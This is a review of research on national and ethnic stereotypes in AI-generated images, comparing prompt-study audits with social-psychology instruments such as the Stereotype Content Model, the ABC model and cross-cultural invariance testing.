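# Measuring national and ethnic stereotypes in AI-generated images with instruments from social psychology

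## What prompt studies of national stereotypes show and leave open

Text-to-image models, or image generators, are AI systems that produce images from a written description called a prompt. When the prompt names a nationality or an ethnic group, the people in the image often look, dress and live as outsiders expect that group to. Most of the evidence for this comes from prompt studies, in which researchers generate images from prompts they chose for that study and count or describe what appears. Social psychologists instead measure stereotypes using rating scales with fixed wording and scoring, which they test before relying on them. Whether these scales would improve audits of image generators depends partly on how much prompt studies have already established.

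A stereotype is a generalised belief that members of a group have a certain personality, appearance or ability. Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, break this belief into five parts: the target group, the attribute, the association between the two, the perceiver who holds it, and the context that gives it meaning. Most benchmarks leave out the perceiver, which is a serious omission for nationality because people in different regions know different stereotypes of the same group. Nationality has also had less attention than other categories. Among 4,140 papers on language technology that mention stereotypes, Davani and colleagues found gender in 54.1% and region or nationality in 16.4%.

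### From prompt to picture

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A second network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by those numbers. A decoder then expands the compressed result into pixels. These networks learned from huge collections of images and text, largely from the web, so what usually appears with a word there tends to appear with it in the generated images.

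A prompt can mention a man and his car without describing the car's condition, but an image has to show it in some condition. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the problem to the model having to supply every visible detail that the prompt omits, which it does from the norms of its training data. For *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the generator's internal state partway through. In one example, the prompt "capital letter a" specifies no colour, and the letter comes out dark green. Answers about layout and lighting were nearly as accurate early in the process as late, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably as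 the noise cleared, which is consistent with the scene being settled before the clothes.

Newer image generators still use stereotypes to fill in details that a prompt leaves out. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, with prompts that left a stereotyped attribute open. All four averaged above 3 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5. Because a generator in the test, Qwen-Image, had already stereotyped these scenes, the result shows that stereotyped defaults persist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

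### Representation, portrayal and offence

Representation means which groups appear in images, such as whether a hundred requests for "a nurse" ever produce anyone who looks Filipino. Portrayal means how a group looks when it does appear. If every request for "a Filipino nurse" produces a run-down clinic, the problem is portrayal, and adding more Filipino nurses to the output would only produce more images like these. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction between representation bias and stereotyping bias.

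Offensiveness is separate from both. Psychologists who follow Gordon Allport treat prejudice as an overgeneralised belief combined with antipathy, as *The process of racial discrimination* explains, and the belief can exist without the antipathy. *The GAB-A* gives the example that Germans are reliable and punctual, which is both a stereotype and a compliment. An image can also offend without reflecting a stereotype. When the news outlet Rest of World had the generator Midjourney produce plates of Chinese food in 2023, the images often showed three chopsticks, which a Hong Kong food scholar called extremely inauspicious, though no one believes that Chinese people eat with three. An audit that asks viewers only whether an image offends them would therefore miss complimentary stereotypes and flag offensive details that aren't stereotypes.

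### The early prompt studies

Bianchi and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. They asked it for images of a man of a given nationality with his car. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. The paper prints two randomly chosen images per prompt as striking examples, and the researchers defend this choice by arguing that examples move people to act. For their quantitative results, they used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space so that their similarity can be computed. When prompts asked for a front door without naming a place, 99% of the images were more similar to the "North America" version than to the Asian or African one.

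Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used the same kind of similarity on a larger set of 136 prompts covering 27 countries, with 50 images each, from Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the prompt gave no country, the images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.77 to those of a person from the USA and 0.31 to those of a person from Papua New Guinea. Besides this difference in representation, the study found one in portrayal, as the images for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia varied far less among themselves than those for the USA or the UK. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases but reply that Stable Diffusion uses the same CLIP representations internally, which makes the measure relevant to the generator, though not neutral.

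Rest of World generated 3,000 images with Midjourney, 100 for each pairing of five subjects with six countries, and counted objects in them by eye. A sombrero or similar hat appeared in 99 of the 100 images of "a Mexican person", and a turban or similar headwear appeared in 92 of the 100 images of "an Indian person". All 100 images of "an American person" contained a US flag.

The results of the three studies point in the same direction, but they can't be combined, because a similarity of 0.31 and a count of 99 hats have no common unit.

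### Alsudais: 206 nationalities, five activities

Later audits are larger, but most study subjects other than national stereotypes. Smith and colleagues sort the work from 2022 to 2025 into manual audits, where people count or review images or report on them in interviews; automated audits, where software labels the images; and benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts and tests. The most common subjects are gender, race or skin tone, and occupation. Many audits compare the output with a target, such as an equal split or national workforce figures. Few justify their choice of target, and few specify how large a deviation would count as a failure.

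*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) applied a manual count to images of people from nearly every country, made with two commercial generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The study started with a World Bank list of 209 countries but dropped South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because the generators' safety systems blocked prompts naming them. All three have seen recent armed conflict, so the gaps are not random. Each generator produced one image for every pairing of the remaining 206 nationalities with five everyday activities, 2,060 images in all.

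An image was labelled "traditional" if at least one person's outfit appeared traditional. Clothing typical of the wider region qualified even if it belonged to a neighbouring country. In soccer images, the person could be a spectator. A second label, used only for soccer and jogging, marked clothes unsuited to the exercise, such as robes or suits on the players or runners.

Traditional attire appeared in 28.4% of the images overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. The share for low-income countries was 53.3%, although the link with income was weaker than the link with region. Impractical clothing appeared in 15.9% of the sports images.

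DALL-E 3 put traditional attire in 31.07% of its images and the more recent Gemini model in 25.73%, but region predicted attire more strongly in Gemini's images. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.50 for Gemini and 0.37 for DALL-E 3. Gemini also produced more impractical sportswear, 18.21% against 13.6%. A lower overall rate of traditional attire can therefore accompany sharper differences between regions, which an audit that reports only the overall rate would miss.

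Alsudais also tested software that other audits might use in place of human labellers. CLIP and two other models scored how well each image matched its prompt. On average, all three gave higher scores to images with traditional attire, though no prompt had asked for it. Without the country's name in the text, two of the three gave higher scores to images with ordinary clothes instead. The scorers appear to associate traditional dress with nationality, much as the generators do. DALL-E 3 is a further complication because a language model rewrites the user's prompt before generation and often inserts the word "traditional".

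### What the count can and cannot establish

In measurement theory, an instrument is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, such as a driving examiner's marking sheet. It is meant to measure one defined thing, and it can itself be tested. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it with other raters, items or images. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilos and a minute later 74 has low reliability. Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics test written in long, tangled sentences, for example, may partly measure reading.

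Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "instrument" more broadly to include any annotation guideline, such as a rule for labelling clothes. They also distinguish whether the definition of the concept is right from whether the procedure captures that definition, two questions that prompt studies tend to conflate.

On the second question, the attire count does fairly well. Clothing, settings, flags and the condition of a house are all visible, and people who disagree about a particular shawl would still find a large gap between 70.4% in one region and 28.4% overall. The reliability of the individual labels is less certain, because Alsudais gives no figure for agreement between labellers and each combination of country, activity and generator rests on a single image. In a small rerun, nine of ten new soccer images for one country again received both labels. But that country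 was chosen because its first images had both labels, so the rerun provides little evidence about the many less extreme cases.

The first question is harder because in some Gulf countries many men wear a long robe to the office, so a robe in a coffee shop there may be ordinary. Whether 70.4% is an exaggeration depends on how often people in the region dress that way while cooking or drinking coffee, and the study has no such figures. Research on occupations can draw on better data. Naik and Nushi, whose work Smith and colleagues review, compared their images with US workforce statistics and found only 8 of 43 occupations within 5% of them. The label for impractical clothing depends less on such figures, because a suit is impractical for soccer however people in the region usually dress.

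Even proof that images exaggerate an association would not show that it is a stereotype, because a stereotype is a belief that someone holds. As Davani and colleagues put it, "not every over-represented association is a stereotype." *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) objects similarly to audits that treat any departure from an equal split as stereotyping. One remedy is to check images against lists of stereotypes that people already recognise, as the ViSAGe dataset does for nationalities.

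Clothing labels also miss how the person in an image comes across. A woman in an embroidered dress gets the same label whether she is running a meeting or looking at the floor while someone else talks. The 71.6% of images without traditional attire get no label for how the person comes across either, though a man in a suit can look shifty or incompetent. These impressions are close to what psychologists regard as the core of a stereotype. The Stereotype Content Model, a leading theory, holds that beliefs about groups vary mainly in warmth (how well-intentioned a group seems) and competence (how able it seems).

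A low count does not prove that a model is free of stereotypes, either. Dai and colleagues prompted a generator for both a stereotyped version of a scene and its opposite, then used two AI judges to identify which version each image showed. For nationality contrasts, both requests succeeded in at most 7% of attempts. When the prompt did not specify nationality, the judges labeled 86% and 93% of the images "neither". If the generator cannot depict an attribute, or the judge cannot detect it, that attribute will score near zero however stereotyped the model is.

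Finally, the results might depend on the prompt. The rates in the Alsudais study vary almost fourfold between activities, but the prompts also differ in other ways.

| Activity | Whom the prompt asks for | Images with traditional attire |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | a couple | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee at a coffee shop | a group | 42.5% |
| Playing soccer in a park | a group | 23.3% |
| Jogging | a group | 19.4% |
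| Working from home | one person, in profile | 12.1% |

The low figure for traditional dress in the working-from-home images may reflect the number of people and the framing as much as any link between laptops and modern dress. An image of one person is less likely to include a traditional outfit than an image of a group, and many of the work images were cropped at the upper body. Alsudais wrote alternative wordings but used them only to score existing images, not to generate new ones.

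Other studies clearly show that prompt wording affects measured bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of gender and occupation, the share of men shown for a given job typically had a standard deviation across five phrasings of about 10 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2's bias score rose by 27.5 points when the prompt asked for a comic instead of a photo, and by 17.4 points when a photo prompt was in Korean instead of English. Neither result is specifically about nationality. There is no obvious reason to expect national stereotypes to vary less with wording, but this is an inference from other kinds of bias measurement.

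Counting clothes can't show whether viewers judge people from one country to be less capable or less trustworthy than people from another when the images show both groups in similar clothes doing the same thing. An instrument from social psychology would have to measure that judgement and test whether it holds up with different viewers, different images and a different prompt.

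## Choosing what to measure: the main psychological models of stereotypes

To measure stereotypes in images, an auditor must first choose which traits to ask about. Psychologists have made this choice in different ways since the 1930s. Some give people a long list of traits and record which ones they pick to describe a group, while others argue that two or three dimensions cover most of what people believe about groups. The choice limits what an audit can find. If a generator makes one nationality look cold, an audit that measures only competence will miss it.

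Psychologists wrote these instruments for rating named groups, such as "Italians". In an audit, raters can use them to describe Italians, which measures the stereotype, or to describe the people in images generated from the prompt "an Italian person", which measures what the images convey. Comparing the two requires using the same items for both. All the instruments below rely on deliberate answers, unlike the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words or pictures.

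### Adjective checklists

In 1933, Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 traits. For each of ten groups, including Germans, Italians, Turks and Americans, the students picked the traits they thought typical and then marked the five most typical. A trait's score is the share of students who chose it. To measure agreement about a group, Katz and Braly found the smallest number of traits that covered half of all the choices. This number would be 2.5 if every student marked the same five traits, and 42 if the choices were spread evenly over the list.

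The students agreed so closely that Katz and Braly doubted personal contact could explain the agreement and attributed it largely to public attitudes. Researchers repeated the exercise at Princeton about every 20 years. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) report in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that the stereotypes mostly became more favourable over time and that students agreed less.

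A checklist is useful for finding out which traits come up, but it has no theory behind it and makes groups hard to compare. If raters mostly pick "industrious" for one nationality and "musical" for another, the two results have no common scale.

### The National Character Survey

The National Character Survey has raters judge every group on the same traits. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, based it on the five-factor model of personality, which describes people by their neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each of the 30 items is a row of five boxes between two opposite descriptions, such as "disorganized, sloppy" and "organized, neat, methodical". Raters mark the box that best fits the typical member of a culture. Each factor has six items, and its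 score is their sum after reverse-scoring those that run in the opposite direction.

The researchers collected 3,989 valid questionnaires in 49 cultures, using 27 languages. Most raters were students describing the typical member of their own culture. Individual raters agreed only modestly, with a median reliability of 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But averages over about 81 raters per culture were very stable, with a median reliability of 0.94 for the 30 items. One person's view of a national character, including that of a researcher running an audit, is therefore a poor guide to the shared stereotype.

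Terracciano and colleagues then checked the stereotypes' accuracy against results from an established personality questionnaire. They used 25,732 self-reports from 30 of the cultures and, from 47 of the cultures, 11,479 descriptions of individuals by people who knew them. Across cultures, the median correlation between believed and measured traits was 0.04, practically zero. The stereotypes also differed far more between cultures than the measured personalities did. The typical German-speaking Swiss scored 28 points higher on believed conscientiousness than the typical Indonesian, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In the descriptions of real individuals, no two cultures were more than 8 points apart. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personalities but nearly opposite images of themselves.

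The mismatch might only mean that raters in some countries are harsher than in others. To test this, the researchers subtracted each person's rating of the typical American from their rating of their own compatriots, and the result barely changed. People might also judge individuals against local standards, which would hide real differences between countries. Terracciano and colleagues reply that measured averages differ between cultures, and in much the same way whether people describe themselves or others describe them. One weakness of the study is that it measured each believed trait with a single item. Still, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013), which used 3,323 descriptions from 26 cultures, again found that stereotypes were only weakly related to measured personality.

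An image generator that makes one nation look neat and another sloppy therefore can't be defended by claiming that the nations' personalities differ that way. However, the stereotypes of Americans and Canadians do match the language each nation uses on Twitter. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* took the words and expressions most typical of American and Canadian tweets and had people rate the personality of someone who would use them. Across the 30 traits, the differences between the two imagined speakers correlated at 0.85 with the differences between the two national stereotypes. Image generators learn from web text as well as images, so they might absorb such stereotypes even where nobody states them, although the study didn't test this.

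Most of the 2005 data describes how nations see themselves, which is its main limitation for an audit. Generated images may reflect what outsiders believe, so raters from other countries would need to answer the same items.

### The Stereotype Content Model

The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) reduces the list of traits to warmth and competence. Fiske and colleagues reason that people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger means well and can act on those intentions. The model predicts that people infer competence from status, because they assume that those with good jobs and money have earned them. It also predicts that people infer a lack of warmth from competition, because a group that seems to want the same resources as their own group seems to have bad intentions.

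In the first of the main studies, 73 students and 38 other adults from Massachusetts rated 23 groups from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Five items measured competence (competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent), and four measured warmth (tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere). Three more items covered status (prestigious jobs, economic success and education), and three covered competition, including whether resources that go to the group are likely to take away from "people like me". The raters reported how American society views each group, not their own opinion, which makes it easier to admit to an unflattering stereotype. A group's score on each dimension is the average over items and raters.

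Across the 23 groups, status and competence correlated at 0.98 among students and 0.97 among the other adults. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53, but this correlation averaged only −0.22 and −0.11 when the researchers calculated it separately for each rater.

The correlation of 0.98 between the status and competence items is high enough to suggest that they measure the same thing. Fiske and colleagues answer that having a prestigious job and being able to do it are different concepts. An experiment described in the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Stereotype Content Model* partly supports the idea that status shapes the stereotype. Participants who read about a fictitious immigrant group thought it competent if its members had been economically successful in their home country, and warm if they came from a country with a reputation for cooperation.

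This matters for images because they are full of signs of status. Raters who find the Ethiopian man in Bianchi and colleagues' images less competent than the American may be responding to his battered car. An auditor can include the status items to see how closely ratings of status and competence correlate, but needs images with the same surroundings to tell whether raters are responding to the person or the car.

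High and low scores on the two dimensions give four combinations, and people typically feel a different emotion toward the groups in each. The BIAS map ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes") extends the model to how people treat those groups.

| Stereotype | Perceived position | Typical emotions | Expected behaviour | Examples from the US studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Admiration, pride | Helping and cooperating | Middle-class people, Christians |
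| Warm but not competent | Low status, not competing | Pity, sympathy | Helping, but also excluding | Elderly people, disabled people |
| Competent but not warm | High status, competing | Envy, jealousy | Cooperating, but also attacking | Rich people, Asians, Jews |
| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, competing for resources | Contempt, disgust | Attacking and excluding | Welfare recipients, homeless people |

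In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick linked stereotypes to behaviour using two surveys with a total of 616 participants and two experiments with 350. Perceived warmth mainly affects active behaviour, such as helping or harassing, while perceived competence mainly affects passive behaviour, such as associating with a group or ignoring it. In the model, emotions connect the stereotype to the behaviour, so people who pity a group may help its members but also exclude them.

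Mixed stereotypes are common for nations too. Fiske and colleagues cite a study of Central and Eastern Europe in which 37 of 58 stereotypes were favourable on one dimension and unfavourable on the other. An audit that measured only how positive an image looks could give a pitied nation and an envied one the same middling score.

The ratings also depend on who gives them. In the US data that W. W. Norton reproduces, the Irish scored about 3.8 for warmth and 3.7 for competence, the British about 3.2 and 3.9, and Turks about 2.7 and 2.9. Americans thus saw the Irish as warm and competent, while other Europeans placed them among the warm but less competent nations.

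### Seventeen immigrant groups in Germany

A test that compares only national groups is more useful for an audit of nationality. *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany* (Froehlich and Schulte, 2019) surveyed 200 people online in 2017. Each participant rated Germans and five groups drawn at random from a list of 17, mostly immigrants from single countries. The warmth items were warm, likable, good-natured and friendly, and the competence items were competent, independent, competitive and capable. As in the American studies, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how Germans in general see each group.

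| Group | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Germans | 3.19 | 4.31 |
| Immigrants from Italy | 3.75 | 3.40 |
| Immigrants from Greece | 3.42 | 2.80 |
| Immigrants from African countries | 3.12 | 2.34 |
| Immigrants from China | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Immigrants from Turkey | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Immigrants from Syria | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Immigrants from Tunisia | 2.64 | 2.20 |

Measuring warmth and competence separately shows differences that a single score would hide. Immigrants from China and from African countries scored within 0.25 points of each other on warmth but 1.5 points apart on competence.

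The data supported the SCM's explanation of these scores less well. Froehlich and Schulte had preregistered a statistical model in which status affected only competence and perceived threat affected only warmth. Threat combined competition for resources with a perceived clash of values. This model fitted the data badly. It fitted well only after they let status and threat each affect both warmth and competence. In the revised model, status still predicted competence most strongly (standardised coefficient 0.77), but it also predicted warmth (0.31) about as strongly as threat did (−0.33).

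Froehlich and Schulte suggest that German debates about immigration mix worries about jobs, welfare and values. Because they revised their model after seeing the data, the revised model needs testing on a new sample. If the pattern holds, warmth and competence should overlap more in an audit that compares only nationalities than they do across a broad range of social groups. Low scores on both might then reflect one underlying impression, such as low status.

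The scores could serve only as a rough benchmark for images. The sample was smaller than the planned 300 people, three quarters of the participants were women, and most were students at one distance-learning university. The ratings also concern immigrants in Germany, whereas a prompt such as "a Tunisian person" may suggest someone living in Tunisia.

### Friendliness, morality, ability and assertiveness

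Warmth and competence each have two facets. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* divides warmth into sociability (e.g. friendly, likeable) and morality (e.g. honest, trustworthy). Morality influences people's overall impressions more than sociability does. Competence consists of ability (e.g. intelligent, skilled) and assertiveness (e.g. confident, determined).

Scales with the same name can measure different facets. All four of Froehlich and Schulte's warmth items concern friendliness, so Italy's score of 3.75 indicates that Germans supposedly find Italian immigrants likable, but not whether they trust them. The original SCM scale includes one item about honesty, "sincere". *The Effects of Occupational Status and Sex-Typed Jobs* uses a longer version with six items per dimension, and three of its warmth items (well-intentioned, trustworthy and sincere) concern intentions or honesty.

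The same image can also score high on one facet and low on another. A smiling street vendor may look friendly but not honest, and a woman who looks at the floor while repairing an engine may seem skilled but unassertive. If an audit averages the facets, opposite stereotypes can cancel out. Each of the four facets needs several items, because a single word such as "sincere" can't give a stable score for morality.

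### The ABC model

Alex Koch and colleagues objected in 2016 that the SCM's designers had chosen the dimensions before raters saw any groups. In their studies, participants named the groups that came to mind, and others arranged these groups on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The researchers then worked out which traits best explained the arrangement. They called the resulting model ABC, after agency, beliefs and communion. Raters place a group between the two ends of each of 16 trait pairs, and the group's score on each dimension is the average of the ratings for that dimension's pairs.

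| Dimension | Trait pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency | powerless–powerful, low status–high status, dominated–dominating, poor–wealthy, unconfident–confident, unassertive–competitive |
| Beliefs | religious–science-oriented, conventional–alternative, conservative–liberal, traditional–modern |
| Communion | untrustworthy–trustworthy, dishonest–sincere, cold–warm, threatening–benevolent, repellent–likable, egoistic–altruistic |

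The ABC model differs from the SCM mainly over warmth, which is one of the two basic dimensions in the SCM. Koch and colleagues found that people spontaneously sorted groups by agency and beliefs. Communion, the ABC model's term for warmth, followed from these two, since groups near the middle on both seemed the most likable. Koch and others, including supporters of the SCM, later traced part of the dispute to how much raters agree. People largely agree on which groups are rich or conservative but disagree more about which are warm, partly because they find groups similar to themselves warmer. An average warmth score can therefore hide disagreement and may depend on who the raters are.

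Status is a cause of perceived competence in the SCM but part of agency in the ABC model. Status and competence correlated at 0.98 in the American data, so this difference may have little effect on how groups rank.

Leaving out beliefs would make a large difference when measuring national stereotypes in images. The attire Alsudais counted probably affects how traditional or modern the people in the images seem. The ABC model includes a traditional–modern item for this impression, but the standard SCM scales do not. An audit using only warmth and competence could therefore miss the best-documented pattern in these images.

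Even three dimensions leave out much of what stereotypes contain. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolas and Caliskan asked three language models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 American social categories. Warmth and competence covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. A fuller list, which added dimensions such as appearance, emotions, health and geographic origin, covered between 88% and 94%. Appearance alone accounted for 6% to 8%. These results come from text, and the share for appearance might well be higher in images.

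### Direction and representativeness

Asking people to rate a group's competence from 1 to 5 makes them give an opinion even if they would never have thought of competence themselves. Researchers can instead ask people to describe the group in their own words, then score the descriptions for direction and representativeness. Direction is whether the words about a dimension, such as competence, place the group high or low on it. Representativeness is how much of the description concerns that dimension.

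Suppose raters give ten words for each of two countries. For country A, eight words are about competence, of which six describe high competence ("clever") and two describe low competence ("clumsy"). For country B, four words are about competence, three high and one low.

- Representativeness is the number of competence words divided by all words, so it is 8/10 = 0.8 for A and 4/10 = 0.4 for B.
- Direction is the number of high words minus the number of low words, divided by the number of competence words. It is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 for A and (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for B.

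Both countries have the same direction score for competence, but competence is twice as prominent in the stereotype of A. Real groups also differ in this way. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, yet they describe nurses mostly with words about warmth and doctors mostly with words about competence.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, tested whether direction and representativeness are distinct in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and in SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. They collected 50 words per term from each model and scored them using dictionaries of warmth and competence words. In ChatGPT, direction explained only 5.1% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6.3% for competence,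 compared with 3.8% and 3.3% in SBERT. For instance, ChatGPT's words for Christians and Hindus were almost equal in the direction of warmth, but far more of the words for Christians were about warmth.

Low figures like these could also come from noisy measurement, since two unreliable scores will hardly correlate even if they measure the same thing. Comparisons with 1,790 American participants make that less likely. Representativeness in ChatGPT correlated with that in the human descriptions at 0.44 for warmth and 0.50 for competence. ChatGPT's direction scores correlated with human representativeness on the same dimension at only −0.05 for warmth and 0.17 for competence. Adding representativeness also improved predictions of how positively people thought society viewed each group.

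Direction and representativeness were less clearly separate when the prompts used surnames instead of group names. In ChatGPT, direction then explained 36.6% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 26.5% for competence. Even so, Hispanic and White surnames had similar direction scores for competence (0.93 and 0.88), while words about competence made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White surnames.

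The same figures may not hold for images, but the distinction still applies. Raters might score images of two nationalities as equally competent, while viewers describe one in terms of work and the other in terms of food and festivals. A rating scale would miss this difference, so researchers who want to detect it need to collect viewers' own descriptions before showing them any list of traits.

### Matching the instrument to the question

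The faces, posture, clothes, possessions and surroundings in a still image can make someone look friendly, confident, rich or traditional. Honesty and tolerance have no comparable visible signs, but raters who have to choose a number will choose one anyway. They may then rely on how much they like the image overall, or on their own beliefs about the nationality they think they see. In the second case, the score would partly measure the raters' stereotypes rather than the generator's. A "cannot tell" option would help identify items that raters cannot judge from an image.

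The two right-hand columns below are judgements about what is visible in a picture. An auditor should check them in a pilot study before deciding which items to keep.

| Audit question | Suitable instrument | A picture can plausibly show | A picture can hardly show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which traits do viewers associate with the images? | Adjective checklist | Neat, cheerful | Honest, loyal |
| Do the images match beliefs about a nation's personality? | National Character Survey | Shy or outgoing, sombre or joyful, sloppy or neat | Dutiful, imaginative, open-minded |
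| Does one nationality look less friendly or less able than another? | SCM scales, with separate facets | Friendly, confident, and skilled if the person is doing a task | Sincere, tolerant |
| Do the images make some nations look poor or old-fashioned? | ABC trait pairs | Poor–wealthy, traditional–modern, and religious if there are symbols or religious dress | Dishonest–sincere, egoistic–altruistic |
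| What do viewers notice most about each nationality? | Free descriptions, scored for direction and representativeness | Appearance, status, emotions | Moral character |
| How might viewers treat the people shown? | Emotion and behaviour items from the BIAS map | Cues that may prompt pity or admiration | The viewer's own reaction, which needs separate questions |

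## Checking that the scale works across cultures

Suppose an auditor shows the same generated images to raters in Brazil and Japan, and the Brazilians give the people in them a higher average score for warmth. The Brazilians may see more warmth in the pictures, but the difference could also arise because a Japanese item differs slightly in meaning from the Portuguese one. A warmth scale has measurement invariance across groups if raters who see the same amount of warmth give the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

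The groups being compared can be the raters or the people they rate. If one panel rates images of both Italians and Ethiopians, the items must work the same way for both nationalities. Raters might take "competitive" as a sign of ambition for one nationality and hostility for the other. The average ratings would then be hard to compare, even though the wording was the same.

### Structure, loadings and intercepts

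Researchers can't observe perceived warmth directly, so they infer it from the answers to several items. They assume that each answer depends on warmth in the same simple way:

item score = intercept + loading × warmth + random error

The loading is how many points an item's score rises when warmth rises by one unit, so an item that has little to do with warmth has a loading near zero. The intercept is the item's starting level, so an item with a low intercept gets low scores even for people who seem fairly warm. Researchers estimate both with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure specified in advance fits the answers. They then constrain more and more of the model to be identical across groups, and stop when it no longer fits.

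| Test | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural invariance) | Which items belong to warmth and which to competence | Only whether the same dimensions exist |
| Same loadings (metric invariance) | Also how strongly each item rises with its dimension | Relationships, such as how closely competence follows status |
| Same intercepts (scalar invariance) | Also the score an item gets at a given level of its dimension | Averages |

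Few scales pass invariance tests on every item, so researchers often accept partial invariance, which allows some items to differ between groups. In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) required at least two items per dimension to be equal across all groups.

Suppose raters in countries A and B see the same amount of warmth in the same images. They score the images from 1 to 5 on four items: friendly, warm, good-natured and sincere. In country A, each item averages 3.5, so the warmth score is 3.5. In country B, people use the translation of "sincere" only for someone they have known for years. Raters hesitate to apply it to a stranger in a picture, so it averages 2.5. Country B's warmth score is therefore (3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 2.5) / 4 = 3.25, and the auditor wrongly concludes that people there find the images colder. The intercept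 for "sincere" differs between the two countries. The test for equal intercepts can detect this because "sincere" is out of line with the other three items.

The test can't detect a rating habit that affects all items equally. If raters in country B avoided high numbers throughout, their scores would look like those of people who saw less warmth. An audit could guard against this by having raters in every country score the same reference images, much as Terracciano and colleagues used ratings of the typical American.

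### The case for universal dimensions

The main evidence that the SCM applies outside the United States comes from *Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009), which surveyed 1,028 people, mostly students, in nine countries and Hong Kong. Forty Belgians rated the groups from the American studies. In seven European Union countries, 755 people rated the EU's 15 member nations at the time. In Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, 233 students rated groups that other students had named from their own societies.

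The European survey is the closest to an audit of nationality. Participants rated how citizens of the European Community view each nation, and the researchers excluded people's ratings of their own nation from the averages. The nations formed three clusters.

| Nations | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, UK | 4.01 | 2.73 |
| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | 3.49 | 3.10 |
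| Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 3.13 | 3.53 |

In both Europe and East Asia, raters used warmth and competence to tell groups apart. In every sample, at least half of the groups scored clearly higher on one dimension than on the other. Groups seen as higher in status also tended to be seen as more competent everywhere, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.87.

The predicted link between competition and a lack of warmth was less consistent. The correlation between competition and warmth was −0.48 in Belgium and −0.39 in South Korea but practically zero in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The competition items were also least reliable in those three countries. The same French wording had a reliability of 0.59 in France but 0.71 in Belgium, so a shared language did not guarantee that the items worked equally well.

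American and Belgian participants place their own and mainstream groups in a cluster high on both warmth and competence, but no such cluster appeared in Hong Kong, Japan or South Korea. On the average of the two dimensions, American and Belgian students rated students 0.29 to 0.49 points above other groups, compared with only 0.02 to 0.18 points in the three East Asian samples. Cuddy and colleagues attribute this to norms of modesty. However, no EU nation reached the high–high cluster either, so an audit that compares only nations may find no such cluster even among Western raters.

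The modesty explanation doesn't fit a larger Chinese sample well. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,315 students to rate how people in China view 41 social groups, and undergraduates and young people were in the cluster rated high in both warmth and competence. Ji and colleagues note that young Chinese people have become more individualist, which might explain the difference. But the two studies also used different lists of groups, and a group's position depends partly on which others are on the list. Social structure correlated strongly with the stereotypes, at 0.81 between status and competence and −0.77 between competition and warmth.

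The Chinese study also had to change the scale. It started with 18 items that earlier research had used often and kept ten, dropping those that loaded weakly or on both dimensions. The eight dropped items included "warm", "competitive" and "independent". Only five of the nine items in the original American scale remained: competent, confident, intelligent, good-natured and sincere. Chinese and American warmth scores therefore come from different questions, even when the scores are equal.

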